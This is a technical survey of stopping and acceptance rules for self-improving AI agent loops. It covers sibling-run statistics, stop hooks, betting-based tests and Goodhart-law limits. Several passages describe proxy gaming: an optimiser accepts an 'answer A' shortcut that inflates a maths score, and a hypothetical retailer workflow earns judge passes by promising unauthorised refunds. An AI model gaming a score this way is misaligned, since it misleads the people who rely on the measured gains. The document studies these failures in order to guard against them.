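To find out when continuing is worthwhile, Zheng and colleagues compared sibling runs, which are runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the time limit. Differences between siblings can't come from task difficulty or the model's general ability. The comparison used two signals, the length of the dry spell and the headroom, which is how far a run's best score lies below a level known to be reachable on the task. Siblings share that level, so a run 10 points behind its sibling has exactly 10 points more headroom.

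The longer a loop went without a new best, the less likely the next step was to produce one. Each doubling of this dry spell cut the odds by 26% on FrontierSWE and by about 8% on AutoLab, where the effect was only borderline significant. The length of the dry spell had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement.

Headroom did predict the size of the next improvement. For a run 10 points behind its siblings, the next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab, where the average was 14.2 points, and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE, where the average was 9.9. Over the next tenth of the time limit, such a run gained 2.4 points more than its siblings on AutoLab and 3.0 points more on FrontierSWE.

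This is partly arithmetic. An improvement usually brings a run to about the score its siblings get, so a run that starts lower gains more. The effect also appeared, more weakly, among runs with middling scores, so it is not limited to runs near the maximum score.

A patience rule would, for example, have treated two runs of the model GLM-5.2 on the same task alike, because each had gone about a tenth of the time limit without a new best score. One run was at 65 points and later gained another 22.7, while the other was at 91 and gained 1.0.

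Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much the agents lost by stopping early. For each run that ended early, they looked for siblings that were still working and scored within 5 points of it. By the deadline, these siblings had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Stricter matching on AutoLab, such as also matching the length of the dry spell, gave estimates between 4.7 and 8.4 points. These estimates are indirect, because nobody made the stopped agents continue. The siblings may have kept working because they had more promising ideas left.

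### A model of when to stop

Zheng and colleagues built a small mathematical model from these findings. At each step, a run has headroom g and has gone time x without improving. One more step produces a new best with probability π(x), which falls as the dry spell gets longer. The new best raises the score by μ(g) points on average, and this amount grows with headroom. The step costs c, expressed in points. Then

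```
expected net gain from one more step  =  π(x) · μ(g) − c
```

For example, suppose the chance of a new best score is 20% just after an improvement and 10% after a long run of steps without one. Suppose also that an improvement closes half the remaining gap on average, and that each step carries a 0.5-point penalty.

| Headroom | Net gain just after an improvement | Net gain after a long dry spell |
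|---|---|---|
| 4 points | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 8 points | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 26 points | +2.1 | +0.8 |

With more than 10 points of headroom, even a stalled run should continue, because one more step is worth its cost even if the run stops straight afterwards. With 5 points or fewer, the run should stop even if it has just improved. Its prospects can't get better, because the best score never falls, so headroom never grows, and the chance of a new best never rises above its current maximum. (The full model also lets the chance decline with elapsed time, which strengthens the argument.)

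The dry spell can affect the decision only between 5 and 10 points. For a stalled run in this range, one more step is not worthwhile on its own, but a new best score would restore the higher chance of further improvements. The model does not determine whether such a run should continue.

In this example, a patience rule that stops a stalled run with 26 points of headroom loses at least 0.8 points, and the minimum loss grows with headroom. With values estimated from the benchmarks, ignoring the dry spell would have left the decision to continue or stop unchanged at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE. The decision would have changed at the remaining steps, so the model does not justify ignoring the dry spell.

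### Replaying the rules on recorded runs

Zheng and colleagues had scores for intermediate versions, so they could test stopping rules without running any agents. They cut recorded runs short, or switched to another recorded run of the same model on the same task, and kept the best score.

| Rule | Comparison | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh run when the agent quits | One run, same time limit | +4.4 | +3.5 |
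| Also start a fresh run after a dry spell lasting 20% of the limit | Fresh run only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Headroom controller | Best tuned simple rule, same average time | +5.9 | +5.4 |
| Same controller with dry spells in place of headroom | Best tuned simple rule, same average time | +2.6 | +1.2 |

Restarting when the agent quits helps mostly by using time the agent would have left unused. Its advantage over a fixed plan of two shorter runs with the same total working time shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points on AutoLab, but was 9.6 points on FrontierSWE. Restarting also depends on keeping the best version from all attempts, because returning the final version from the last attempt scored about 8 points below a single run.

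Restarting a stalled run does worse than continuing it because restarting discards the work already done. Even after 30% of the time limit had passed without an improvement, continuing an AutoLab run beat starting a new one by 6.2 points. This is stronger evidence against restarting stalled runs than against stopping them. A plain patience rule, which only stops stalled runs, scored 8 to 12 points below the headroom controller on AutoLab.

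The controller treats the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task as the reachable level. At regular intervals, it looks up how much other models' runs gained from a point with similar headroom and elapsed time. If the expected gain per unit of time is below a chosen threshold, it ends the run. If the agent quits first, the controller starts a new run.

The table compares results when runs use half the time limit on average. The controller's advantage shrinks to 1 or 2 points when runs use the full limit on average. The advantage remained when Zheng and colleagues chose the settings on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Adding the dry spell as a second signal brought no clear improvement.

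The controller helped most with models that kept working for too long. It added 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which typically used 95% of its time on AutoLab. It made little difference for GPT-5.5, which typically stopped after 21% of its time, but restarting that model after it quit added 13.4 points. A team therefore needs to know whether its model tends to stop too late or too soon before choosing a remedy.

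### Refusing to let an agent stop

A more direct remedy is a stop hook, software that tells an agent to carry on when it tries to finish. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 runs with a stop hook, each lasting 12 or 24 hours, in which six models tried to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI systems. In three runs that the paper highlights, the agent declared the work complete and the hook sent it back, after which the scores rose by 24.8%, 7.3% and 14.0%. Hu and colleagues selected these runs, so the gains don't show how much a stop hook usually helps.

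Their figures for all 150 runs are more informative about patience. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the time limit without one, and in 29 of these the new best was more than 1% higher. AFlow's five rounds out of 20 are also a quarter of the limit, so a rule with the same proportion would have ended about a third of the 150 runs before a later improvement. However, many late gains were small. Among runs that had a positive score by the halfway point, the median gain in the second half was about 3%. Some of the smallest gains may also be due to measurement luck, because the agents received scores from the hidden tests during the run and the benchmark kept the best one.

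Starting again sometimes worked as well as continuing. With the same total computing time, the best of four short runs matched one long run on tasks involving a single operation, but reached only 77% of the long run's performance on tasks involving a whole system. The comparison covered two models and six tasks.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks, found that average progress follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time. Its software also prevents runs from stopping early. Zheng and colleagues report that, for each model they could examine, 31 to 43% of the gains made between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. If progress were perfectly even in the logarithm of time, that share would be 39%. On average, then, each further gain of a given size takes longer than the last, which is a reason to let the patience limit grow with the length of the run.

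A compiler study shows two ways a model can quit too early. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) had a language model propose ways to reorganise the repetitive parts of a program. A compiler rejected any change that would alter the program's results and measured how fast the program ran with each of the others. The model often quit after a large speedup, apparently to avoid spoiling it, or after repeated failures.

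Runs of up to 30 attempts gave a typical speedup of 2.66 times. To get a comparable result, the researchers had to override the model's first five tries at quitting, and pushing further added little. In 2% of cases the model kept trying to stop until the conversation reached its length limit, so a stop hook needs a cap on how many times it makes the model continue. The main model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is obsolete, but the score was unusually trustworthy because it measured speed, which was the actual goal, and the compiler checked correctness.

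A hook that always refuses to let an agent stop can waste a lot of time. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) instead used an external monitor for an agent that was improving a model of how much land burns in wildfires. When the agent went idle, the monitor sent a summary of its evidence to a separate judge model, and reopened the run with instructions only if the evidence looked insufficient. They put this check outside the agent because a prompt can't act once the agent has stopped. They had also tried adding a paragraph to the prompt suggesting that the agent borrow ideas from other fields, but it still stopped after one shallow pass.

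The logs contain two cases of a refused stop. In one, the agent tried new combinations but kept the original model. In the other, the monitor blocked a stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the starting point. Srinivasan and Paragiri call their evidence narrow in scope, and neither case shows that the extra search produced a better fire model. The logs do show that a loop can search for longer without accepting whatever scores highest. The monitor rejected a candidate that led by 0.0007 overall but did much worse in northern forests, and accepted the runner-up.

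### Finding the headroom

The headroom controller needs other runs on the same task, which a company with its own data may not have. When Zheng and colleagues measured headroom against the maximum possible score instead, the controller still gained 2.4 points on AutoLab, but its gain on FrontierSWE, where most scores are far below the maximum, was an insignificant 0.6.

An agent may stop early even when its task comes with a list of goals, so that it can count what remains. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models simulated business tasks of increasing size. Of the failed final answers on the largest tasks, 54% came when the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had over half of its allowed tool calls left. On the smallest tasks, the figure was 2.4%.

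However, a loop with a lot of room to improve may still gain little from continuing. Among runs that had hit an error, the later part of the allowance raised the average share of goals met from 61% to 89% on the smallest tasks, but only from 51% to 57% on the largest.

When a task is either solved or not, there is nothing left to gain after the first correct solution, but the agent may not know it has reached one. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested every intermediate version that coding agents produced while fixing software bugs. In their main experiments, 35 to 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct version. The agents used most of these steps to check their work, which was reasonable because they could not see the benchmark's tests. But in 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, later edits broke it and the run ended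 in failure. A stop hook would make such runs longer, so anyone who uses one should also save the earlier versions and have a way to recognise the best one.

Zheng and colleagues measured the gains in their replays with the benchmarks' own scores. Their model assumes that headroom never grows, which is safe for the best score so far but not for a workflow's true value, which an accepted edit can reduce. Each restart also adds candidates to choose from, so when scores are noisy, the best score overstates the true value by more.

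Suppose the retailer's loop has stalled with 38 of 50 emails passing, while loops with three other editing models ended at 43, 44 and 46. The 75th percentile of those three scores is 45, so the stalled loop seems to have a headroom of 7 emails. But each final score is the best of many on the same 50 emails, so some of the difference may be luck. Staff could get a fairer estimate by grading all four workflows on emails that none of the loops used. They might also find that the workflow with 46 passes reached that score by promising unauthorised refunds. If so, running the stalled loop longer to close the gap could lead it to produce a workflow that makes the same promises.

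## What can a statistical stopping rule guarantee?

A patience rule counts failed rounds regardless of how they failed. A candidate that matches the incumbent on all 50 emails counts as one failure, and so does a candidate that spoils ten replies. A statistical rule can use the result on each email, and it has a stated limit on how often it goes wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains that picking the best measured score carries no such limit. To get this limit, a team has to state a hypothesis, such as "this candidate is no better than the incumbent", and decide how often it can tolerate rejecting that hypothesis when it is true.

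Ordinary significance tests work poorly in loops because they assume that a team fixes the amount of data in advance and looks at the result once. Checking a test with a 5% error rate at five evenly spaced points as the data come in raises the error rate to about 14%. If the team never stops checking, the test will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem, and the simplest way to build one is to treat the test as a series of bets.

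### Testing by betting

Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin favours heads. The gambler starts with £1 and bets half of their current wealth on heads before every toss, at even odds. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.5. If the coin is fair, these average to 1, so the expected wealth stays at £1 however long the game lasts. The expected wealth shrinks if the coin favours tails and grows only if it favours heads, so a large fortune is evidence that the coin favours heads.

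Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, turns this into an error rate:

```
if the hypothesis is true:   P( wealth ever reaches 1/α )  ≤  α
```

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching £20. Every bet is fair or worse, so no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above £1. If the gambler reaches £20 with probability p, the expected wealth is at least £20p, so p can be at most 1/20. This limit covers all the tosses together, so the gambler can check after each one and stop at any time.

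Statisticians call this kind of wealth record an e-process. It never goes below zero, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops. The gambler may change the stake from toss to toss, as long as they choose it before seeing the outcome.

### PACE's acceptance test

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses such a bet as an acceptance rule. The test runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items and skips items that both pass or both fail. The wealth grows by half when only the candidate succeeds and halves when only the incumbent does. The loop replaces the incumbent with the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects the candidate if the items run out first. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent therefore has at most a 5% chance of acceptance.

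Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so approval takes at least eight wins. After one early loss it takes ten wins, and after two it takes eleven. In a 16-item set, a candidate would have to fix at least half the items, so the test can rarely approve anything. The retailer's incumbent fails on 14 of its 50 emails, and a candidate would have to fix at least eight of those 14.

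A larger set does not always solve the problem. When half the wealth is staked on each item where the two versions differ, it tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of those items. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is below 49%, even with unlimited items. Staking a fifth of the wealth would eventually detect the improvement, but the quickest possible approval would then take 17 straight wins instead of eight.

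ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 57 points. PACE accepted only that edit. The plain rule, which keeps any edit that scores higher, accepted 3.4 edits per run. Of these, 42% brought no improvement on separate audit items, but the overall gain was the same as with PACE. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. The plain rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The plain rule's edits lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but did not lower the largest model's.

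A 57-point gain is easy to detect. When the available gain was only about 18 points, the plain rule obtained all of it and PACE obtained 14 points. This is consistent with Hu and Tang's finding that stricter acceptance did not improve whole runs.

The 5% limit also applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so if a loop proposes 20 useless edits, PACE may accept one of them on average. The proof does not cover cases where earlier results on the same items influence later edits, which ZayxShawn treats as a question to be tested by experiment.

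### Betting that the loop has stalled

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) uses bets to decide when to stop the loop. The gambler bets against the hypothesis that the edits are still worthwhile.

The team first chooses the smallest gain per round that it considers worthwhile, ε. Yin and colleagues mostly use 0.01, or one percentage point. In every round, the loop already scores the candidate and the incumbent on the same items. For each item, let X be 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that the expected average of X is at least ε in every round. Each item then changes the gambler's wealth:

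```
new wealth  =  wealth · [ 1 + λ · (ε − X) ]
```

The stake λ lies between 0 and 0.5. With λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the possible results are:

| Result on the item | X | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both versions | 0 | 1.004 |
| Only the candidate succeeds | 1 | 0.604 |
| Only the incumbent succeeds | −1 | 1.404 |

PACE ignores ties, but here a tie counts slightly against the hypothesis, because it falls short of the required gain of 0.01.

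Suppose the set has 200 items and the edits no longer change any results. Each round multiplies the wealth by 1.004²⁰⁰, or about 2.2. The wealth after successive rounds is 2.2, 4.9, 11.0 and 24.4, so it passes 20 in round four, which triggers the alarm.

A single wealth record would be slow to raise the alarm after a good start. If the first edit fixed 20 of the 200 items and broke none, the wealth would fall to about 0.00009 and take another 16 tied rounds to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Yin and colleagues therefore start a new record with a wealth of 1 each round and keep the older ones running. The alarm goes off when any record reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at their usual setting of δ = 0.05. In this example, the record that starts in round two passes 20 in round five.

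The procedure also uses these records to choose which version to return. It takes the starting round of the record with the most wealth as its estimate of when the stall began, because a record that started earlier lost wealth on real improvements and one that started later leaves out some of the evidence. It then returns the incumbent from just before that round, which in the example is the version from round one. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed stake and a clean switch from progress to stall, the error in the estimated round shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items.

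The size of the set also affects how long the alarm takes. With the same settings and nothing but ties, the numbers are:

| Items in the set | Tied rounds before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 16 | 47 |
| 50 | 16 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 200 | 4 |

With 50 emails, the retailer would get an alarm only in round 16 of a 20-round loop. With 16 emails, it would get none.

Real candidates usually change some results, and then the wealth can move much faster. On 200 items, a candidate with 5 wins and 15 losses multiplies the wealth by 27, enough to raise the alarm in a single round. A candidate with 10 wins and 10 losses has no net gain, but it cuts the wealth to 0.39 of its previous value. In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues reduced this drop by adapting the stake to earlier rounds, so that the gambler stakes less when many results change in both directions.

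### Savings and losses in recorded runs

The main experiments used SkillOpt, the optimiser that edits a text file of advice, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. SearchQA and OfficeQA questions require finding facts in supplied material. The last column gives the early version's accuracy on held-out items minus that of the version the full run selected, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Items in the set | Alarm | Version returned | Tokens saved | Held-out difference |
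|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 200 | Round 4 of 40 | Round 1 | 91.6% | +0.43 (−1.10 to 1.96) |
| GSM8K | 200 | Round 4 of 40 | Round 1 | 89.8% | −0.80 (−1.91 to 0.31) |
| OfficeQA | 24 | Round 8 of 16 | Round 4 | 48.4% | −1.16 (−8.72 to 6.39) |

Yin and colleagues conclude that stopping early caused no clear loss, since every interval includes zero, but the OfficeQA interval is wide enough to include a loss of eight points. Yin and colleagues also repeated the SearchQA and GSM8K runs with two other models, and the version stopped early did worse in four of the six combinations of benchmark and model. Averaged over all six, it scored 0.66 points lower, with a standard error of about 0.31 if the comparisons are independent. Stopping early therefore probably caused a small loss, though many teams would accept that to use 69 to 93% fewer tokens.

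The saving depends on the full run's budget, and would have looked even larger with a budget of 400 rounds. Yin and colleagues compare the detector only with full runs. A fixed limit of four rounds would have stopped the first two runs in the table at the same point. But the detector did adapt to slower progress in other runs. With the model Qwen3-32B on SearchQA, the detector raised the alarm in round 12 and the procedure returned the incumbent from round 8.

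On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the selection score rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the detector raised no alarm. This is a single run, but it shows that the detector does not stop every loop after a few rounds.

On LiveMath, a set of mathematics questions, SkillOpt found a real improvement early, then made little progress for many rounds. In round 16 it accepted an instruction for the model to answer "A" without reasoning. The score jumped because "A" happened to be the correct answer unusually often. The detector would have stopped this run in round 8 and returned the version from round 1.

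The LiveMath selection set had only 18 items, so ties alone would have taken at least 34 rounds to trigger the alarm. The evidence must have come mainly from candidates that did worse than the incumbent. The detector avoided the "A" trick because the trick came late, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. If SkillOpt had found the trick in round 3, the detector would have counted the jump in score as progress, and the procedure could have returned the version that used it.

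### Twenty rounds on average

With δ = 0.05, Yin and colleagues prove that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ = 20 rounds. This guarantee is much weaker than limiting the chance of a false alarm during the whole run to 5%. A rule that stopped the loop at random, with a 5% chance in each round, would also last 20 rounds on average, and it would cut short 87% of 40-round runs.

The restarts weaken the guarantee. Each wealth record has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 by mistake, but a 40-round run has 40 records. To keep the combined chance below 5%, the threshold would have to be 40/0.05, or 800. In the example with 200 tied items, that would delay the alarm from round four to round nine. In the recorded runs, raising the threshold from 20 to 100 delayed the GSM8K alarm by one round and did not delay the SearchQA alarm, so with 200 items a stricter threshold may add little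 delay.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee against false alarms assumes every candidate so far has had an expected gain of at least ε. Productive loops rarely meet this condition, because they propose many bad edits and reject them. Suppose 20% of edits gain 5 points and 80% lose 2 points. The average edit loses 0.6 points, but a loop that kept only the good ones would gain one point per round on average. The detector could stop this loop quickly without violating its guarantee. Averaging over the edits the loop might have proposed would not make the proof apply, because a good or bad edit affects many items at once, and the proof requires results on different items to be independent once the candidate is known.

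Choosing an earlier version also assumes that a stall will last, which early evidence generally cannot establish. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two systems with the same model, first update and evidence about that update. One then gains a further quarter of the maximum reward, while the other never improves again. No test based on the first step alone can tell them apart. The late improvements in Zheng and colleagues' runs suggest that temporary stalls are common in practice too.

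The independence assumption is also harder to satisfy than it looks. If the model provider has an outage while a candidate is being scored, 30 items may fail for one reason, but the wealth grows as if there were 30 separate pieces of evidence. A team that reuses the same 200 items can treat them as fixed and the model's random sampling as the only source of chance. Independence is then plausible, but the guarantee covers only the expected score on those 200 items. To say anything about new questions, the team has to treat the items as random draws, but after the first round the edits depend on earlier results for those same draws.

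Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the measured score. Suppose an edit makes the retailer's workflow promise unauthorised refunds, and ten more emails pass. Those ten wins multiply the gambler's wealth by about 0.006 before ties are counted, so the detector registers strong evidence for continuing the loop.

### One error budget for many edits

A loop with no fixed limit on rounds can still keep its total risk of a bad acceptance below 5%. The team has to divide the 5% among the edits so that the shares never add up to more than that. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest method, which is to halve the share each time, starting with 2.5% for the first edit and 1.25% for the second. This works if each test's error rate stays within its share whatever happened in earlier rounds.

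Halving the share with each edit uses up the budget quickly. Shares proportional to 1/k², where k is the edit's number, also have a finite total but leave more for later edits. The table shows how many straight wins an edit would need under PACE's bets if the team replaced the constant threshold of 20 with 1 divided by the edit's share.

| Error allowed per edit | First edit | Fifth edit | Twentieth edit |
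|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5%, as in PACE | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Halving shares | 10 | 16 | 42 |
| Shares proportional to 1/j² for edit j | 9 | 17 | 24 |

The retailer's incumbent has only 14 failures to fix, so both schedules would make approval impossible well before the twentieth edit.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses shares proportional to 1/(k·log²(k+1)), which also add up to a fixed total over an infinite series. The shares must be scaled correctly, because a natural-looking version of the formula would give shares totalling 1.69 times the budget. Sengupta leaves open whether the limit still holds when an agent's edits change the data used to judge it.

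Choosing the analysis method before seeing the data reduced false positives in one experiment. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models searched for ways to analyse experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When they searched over ten rounds on the complete data, 9.6 to 12.5% of their final results were falsely significant, compared with an expected 5%. When they had to fix each method before its batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%.

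Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, offer a scheme, REUSE, that needs no fresh data after the start. It tests every candidate on the same items but reveals only which candidate, if any, it accepted. As in the proof for the Ladder, each possible sequence of decisions leads to only one next proposal, so the scheme divides the error budget among all the sequences that could occur. With one candidate per round, the share for round t after p acceptances is

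```
share  =  α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) ]
```

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05, the share in round 20 after three acceptances is about six in a billion. A candidate would need at least 28 wins, even without a single loss.

This is workable with thousands of items. Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that classifies types of forest cover, with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds. Over 30 runs with 2,000 selection items, the results were:

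| Acceptance rule | Held-out gain (points) | Accepted edits per run | Accepted edits that did not help, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best scorer | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% split evenly over all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE removed the useless edits without lowering final performance, but it did not improve on the plain rule either. Its guarantee also requires a selection set that was not used in earlier development, and it fails if the editing model sees scores or individual results from that set. AFlow's logs would break this condition, and so would an engineer who read the failed emails from that set and suggested a fix.

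A team can instead limit the share of accepted edits that are bad. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that a team can do this using the final wealths of several tests, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, apply the idea to loops with a fixed number of rounds. Their proof corrects for reused items, but the team has to guess how large the correction should be. Their main settings guarantee only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted edits lose ten points or more.

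With their rule, the share of accepted edits that brought no improvement fell from 46% to 3% across six combinations of task and model. The final gain averaged 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for the plain rule and 22.4 for PACE. The lead over the plain rule is about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it could be due to chance. Two stricter rules limit the chance of accepting even one bad edit. One accepted no edits in 30 runs, and the other accepted three.

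Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, makes the opposite choice from REUSE and requires new items for every candidate. The editing model may learn from old results, because the next candidate never faces the same items. Each candidate also needs a second new sample, on which both the usual judge and a more trusted procedure grade the work. For the retailer, the trusted procedure would be grading by staff. The candidate's guaranteed gain is then

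```
measured gain − √(2·ln(1/e)/n) − [ judge's average overstatement + √(8·ln(1/c)/m) ]
```

n and m are the sizes of the two samples, and e and c are their shares of the error budget, which shrink with the square of the candidate's number. The judge's overstatement is the candidate's gain as measured by the judge minus its gain as measured by the trusted procedure. The loop accepts the candidate only if the result exceeds a margin chosen in advance and separate tests show no unacceptable loss in the abilities the team wants to protect.

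The two square roots make the rule very hard to pass. With a total budget of 5%, one test per candidate and 1,000 emails in each sample, they subtract 27 points from the first candidate's gain and 43 points from the twentieth's. With 50 emails in each sample, they subtract more than 100 points, so no candidate could pass. The formula does not account for how often the two versions agree, so it subtracts just as much even when the results vary little.

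Lonkar tested the rule only in a simulation, in which good candidates gained 25 points and bad ones lost 10. When the judge exaggerated every gain by 25 points, a version of the rule without the second sample accepted at least one bad candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs, while the full rule accepted none. But with 5,000 items in each sample, the full rule accepted only 53 to 76% of the good candidates, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all.

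## Can any stopping rule protect the true objective?

Statistical stopping rules can make guarantees about measured gains, but the retailer wants emails answered well. Suppose the judge's pass count rises steadily over six rounds. In case A, the judge is right about every reply. In case B, every edit from round 3 on gains passes by making replies promise unauthorised refunds, and the number of good replies falls.

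| Round | Emails the judge passes | Good replies, case A | Good replies, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 38 | 38 | 34 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 5 | 42 | 42 | 30 |
| 6 | 44 | 44 | 28 |

The best round to stop is round 6 in case A and round 2 in case B. A rule that uses only the pass counts has the same input in both cases, so it must stop at the same round in both. Stopping at round 2 gives up 8 good replies in case A, and continuing to round 6 loses 8 in case B. Stopping at round 4 limits the loss to at most 4 in either case, which is the best guarantee such a rule can give, even if it chooses the round at random.

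Even this guarantee assumes that case B is the worst case. If later edits could do unlimited hidden damage, no rule that lets the loop run past round 2 could have a guarantee. Collecting more data on the pass count doesn't help, and neither does fitting a curve to it. Gao and colleagues could fit rise-and-fall curves only because a gold model supplied the true values. A rule that protects the true objective therefore needs some information besides the score.

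### A limit on how wrong the score can be

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from a limit on the proxy's error. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's expected reward rises as its point moves in that direction. After removing any parts of the rewards that can't affect how policies compare, they measure the proxy's error as the angle between its direction and the true reward's direction. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

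Optimising the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the polytope. The policy then moves along that side, and at each corner its path turns further from the proxy's direction. True reward could start to fall at any turn.

Suppose the true reward's direction is within θ degrees of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy then makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward. The step is certain to raise true reward if that sum is below 90 degrees, so the loop should stop once φ exceeds 90 − θ. The proxy gain per unit of distance is |R| · cos φ, where |R| is the length of the proxy's vector, so the same rule is

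```
stop when   proxy gain / distance moved   <   |R| · sin θ
```

For example, let |R| be 1 and θ be 30 degrees, so the true reward may lean up to 30 degrees to either side of the proxy. The run first moves 3 units in the proxy's direction. It then follows a side that leans 40 degrees to the right for 2 units, and another that leans 75 degrees to the right for 2 units.

| Part of the run | Angle with proxy | Proxy gain per unit | True gain per unit if true reward leans 30° left | True gain per unit if it leans 30° right |
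|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| First side | 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Second side | 75° | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.71 |

Since sin 30° is 0.5, the rule stops the run before the second side. This avoids a loss of 0.5 if the true reward leans left, but gives up a gain of 1.4 if it leans right.

The rule agrees with Theorem 1 in the paper. Under that theorem, some true reward within the limit is higher for the current policy than for the next one exactly when the proxy gain per unit of distance is below |R| · sin θ. The paper allows limits up to 180 degrees, but the formula works only up to 90. At 180 degrees the true reward could be the exact opposite of the proxy, yet the formula would never stop a run whose proxy score was rising. Under Corollary 1, if the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, the rule stops where the worst-case true gain is highest.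 In the example, the worst-case true gain since the start is 2.6 at the first corner, 3.3 at the second and 2.8 at the end, so the second corner is the best place to stop. The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is the wrong way round, so implementations should follow the corollary.

Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often true reward declines. They generated small environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and drew pairs of random reward functions. One function in each pair was the true reward, and blends of the two served as proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on the mix of blends tested and includes even tiny declines, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies used in practice will fail.

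With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every decline, but average losses were 10 to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can leave less true reward than unrestricted optimisation, and recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If the assumed angle is too small, the protection can fail completely. In the example, if the true reward leaned 55 degrees left, it would already fall along the first side, where the rule lets the run continue.

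The retailer would struggle to use this rule. It requires measuring how far each edit moves the workflow's behaviour, which is hard for free-form replies because they have no short list of states and actions. The retailer would also need to know the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from expert judgement or from how the proxy was learned. If one false refund promise does far more harm than one good reply does good, the true reward points mostly away from such promises. The judge's score doesn't account for them, so the angle would be close to 90 degrees and the rule would stop the loop almost at once.

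### True grades for some of the outputs

Staff grades would easily distinguish cases A and B, because at round 6 staff would approve 44 replies in case A and 28 in case B. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses true grades to choose n in best-of-n sampling.

The HedgeTune method relies on a theorem about the shape of the true-reward curve. As n grows, the average true reward of the chosen answer either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising. The theorem requires that every increase in n shifts probability towards answers with higher proxy scores, with a larger relative increase the higher the score. Best-of-n meets this condition.

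As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the judge ranks all the replies a model might write. The bottom half are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% promise false refunds, and the top 0.1% are good again. The chance that the chosen reply is good is then

```
0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ
```

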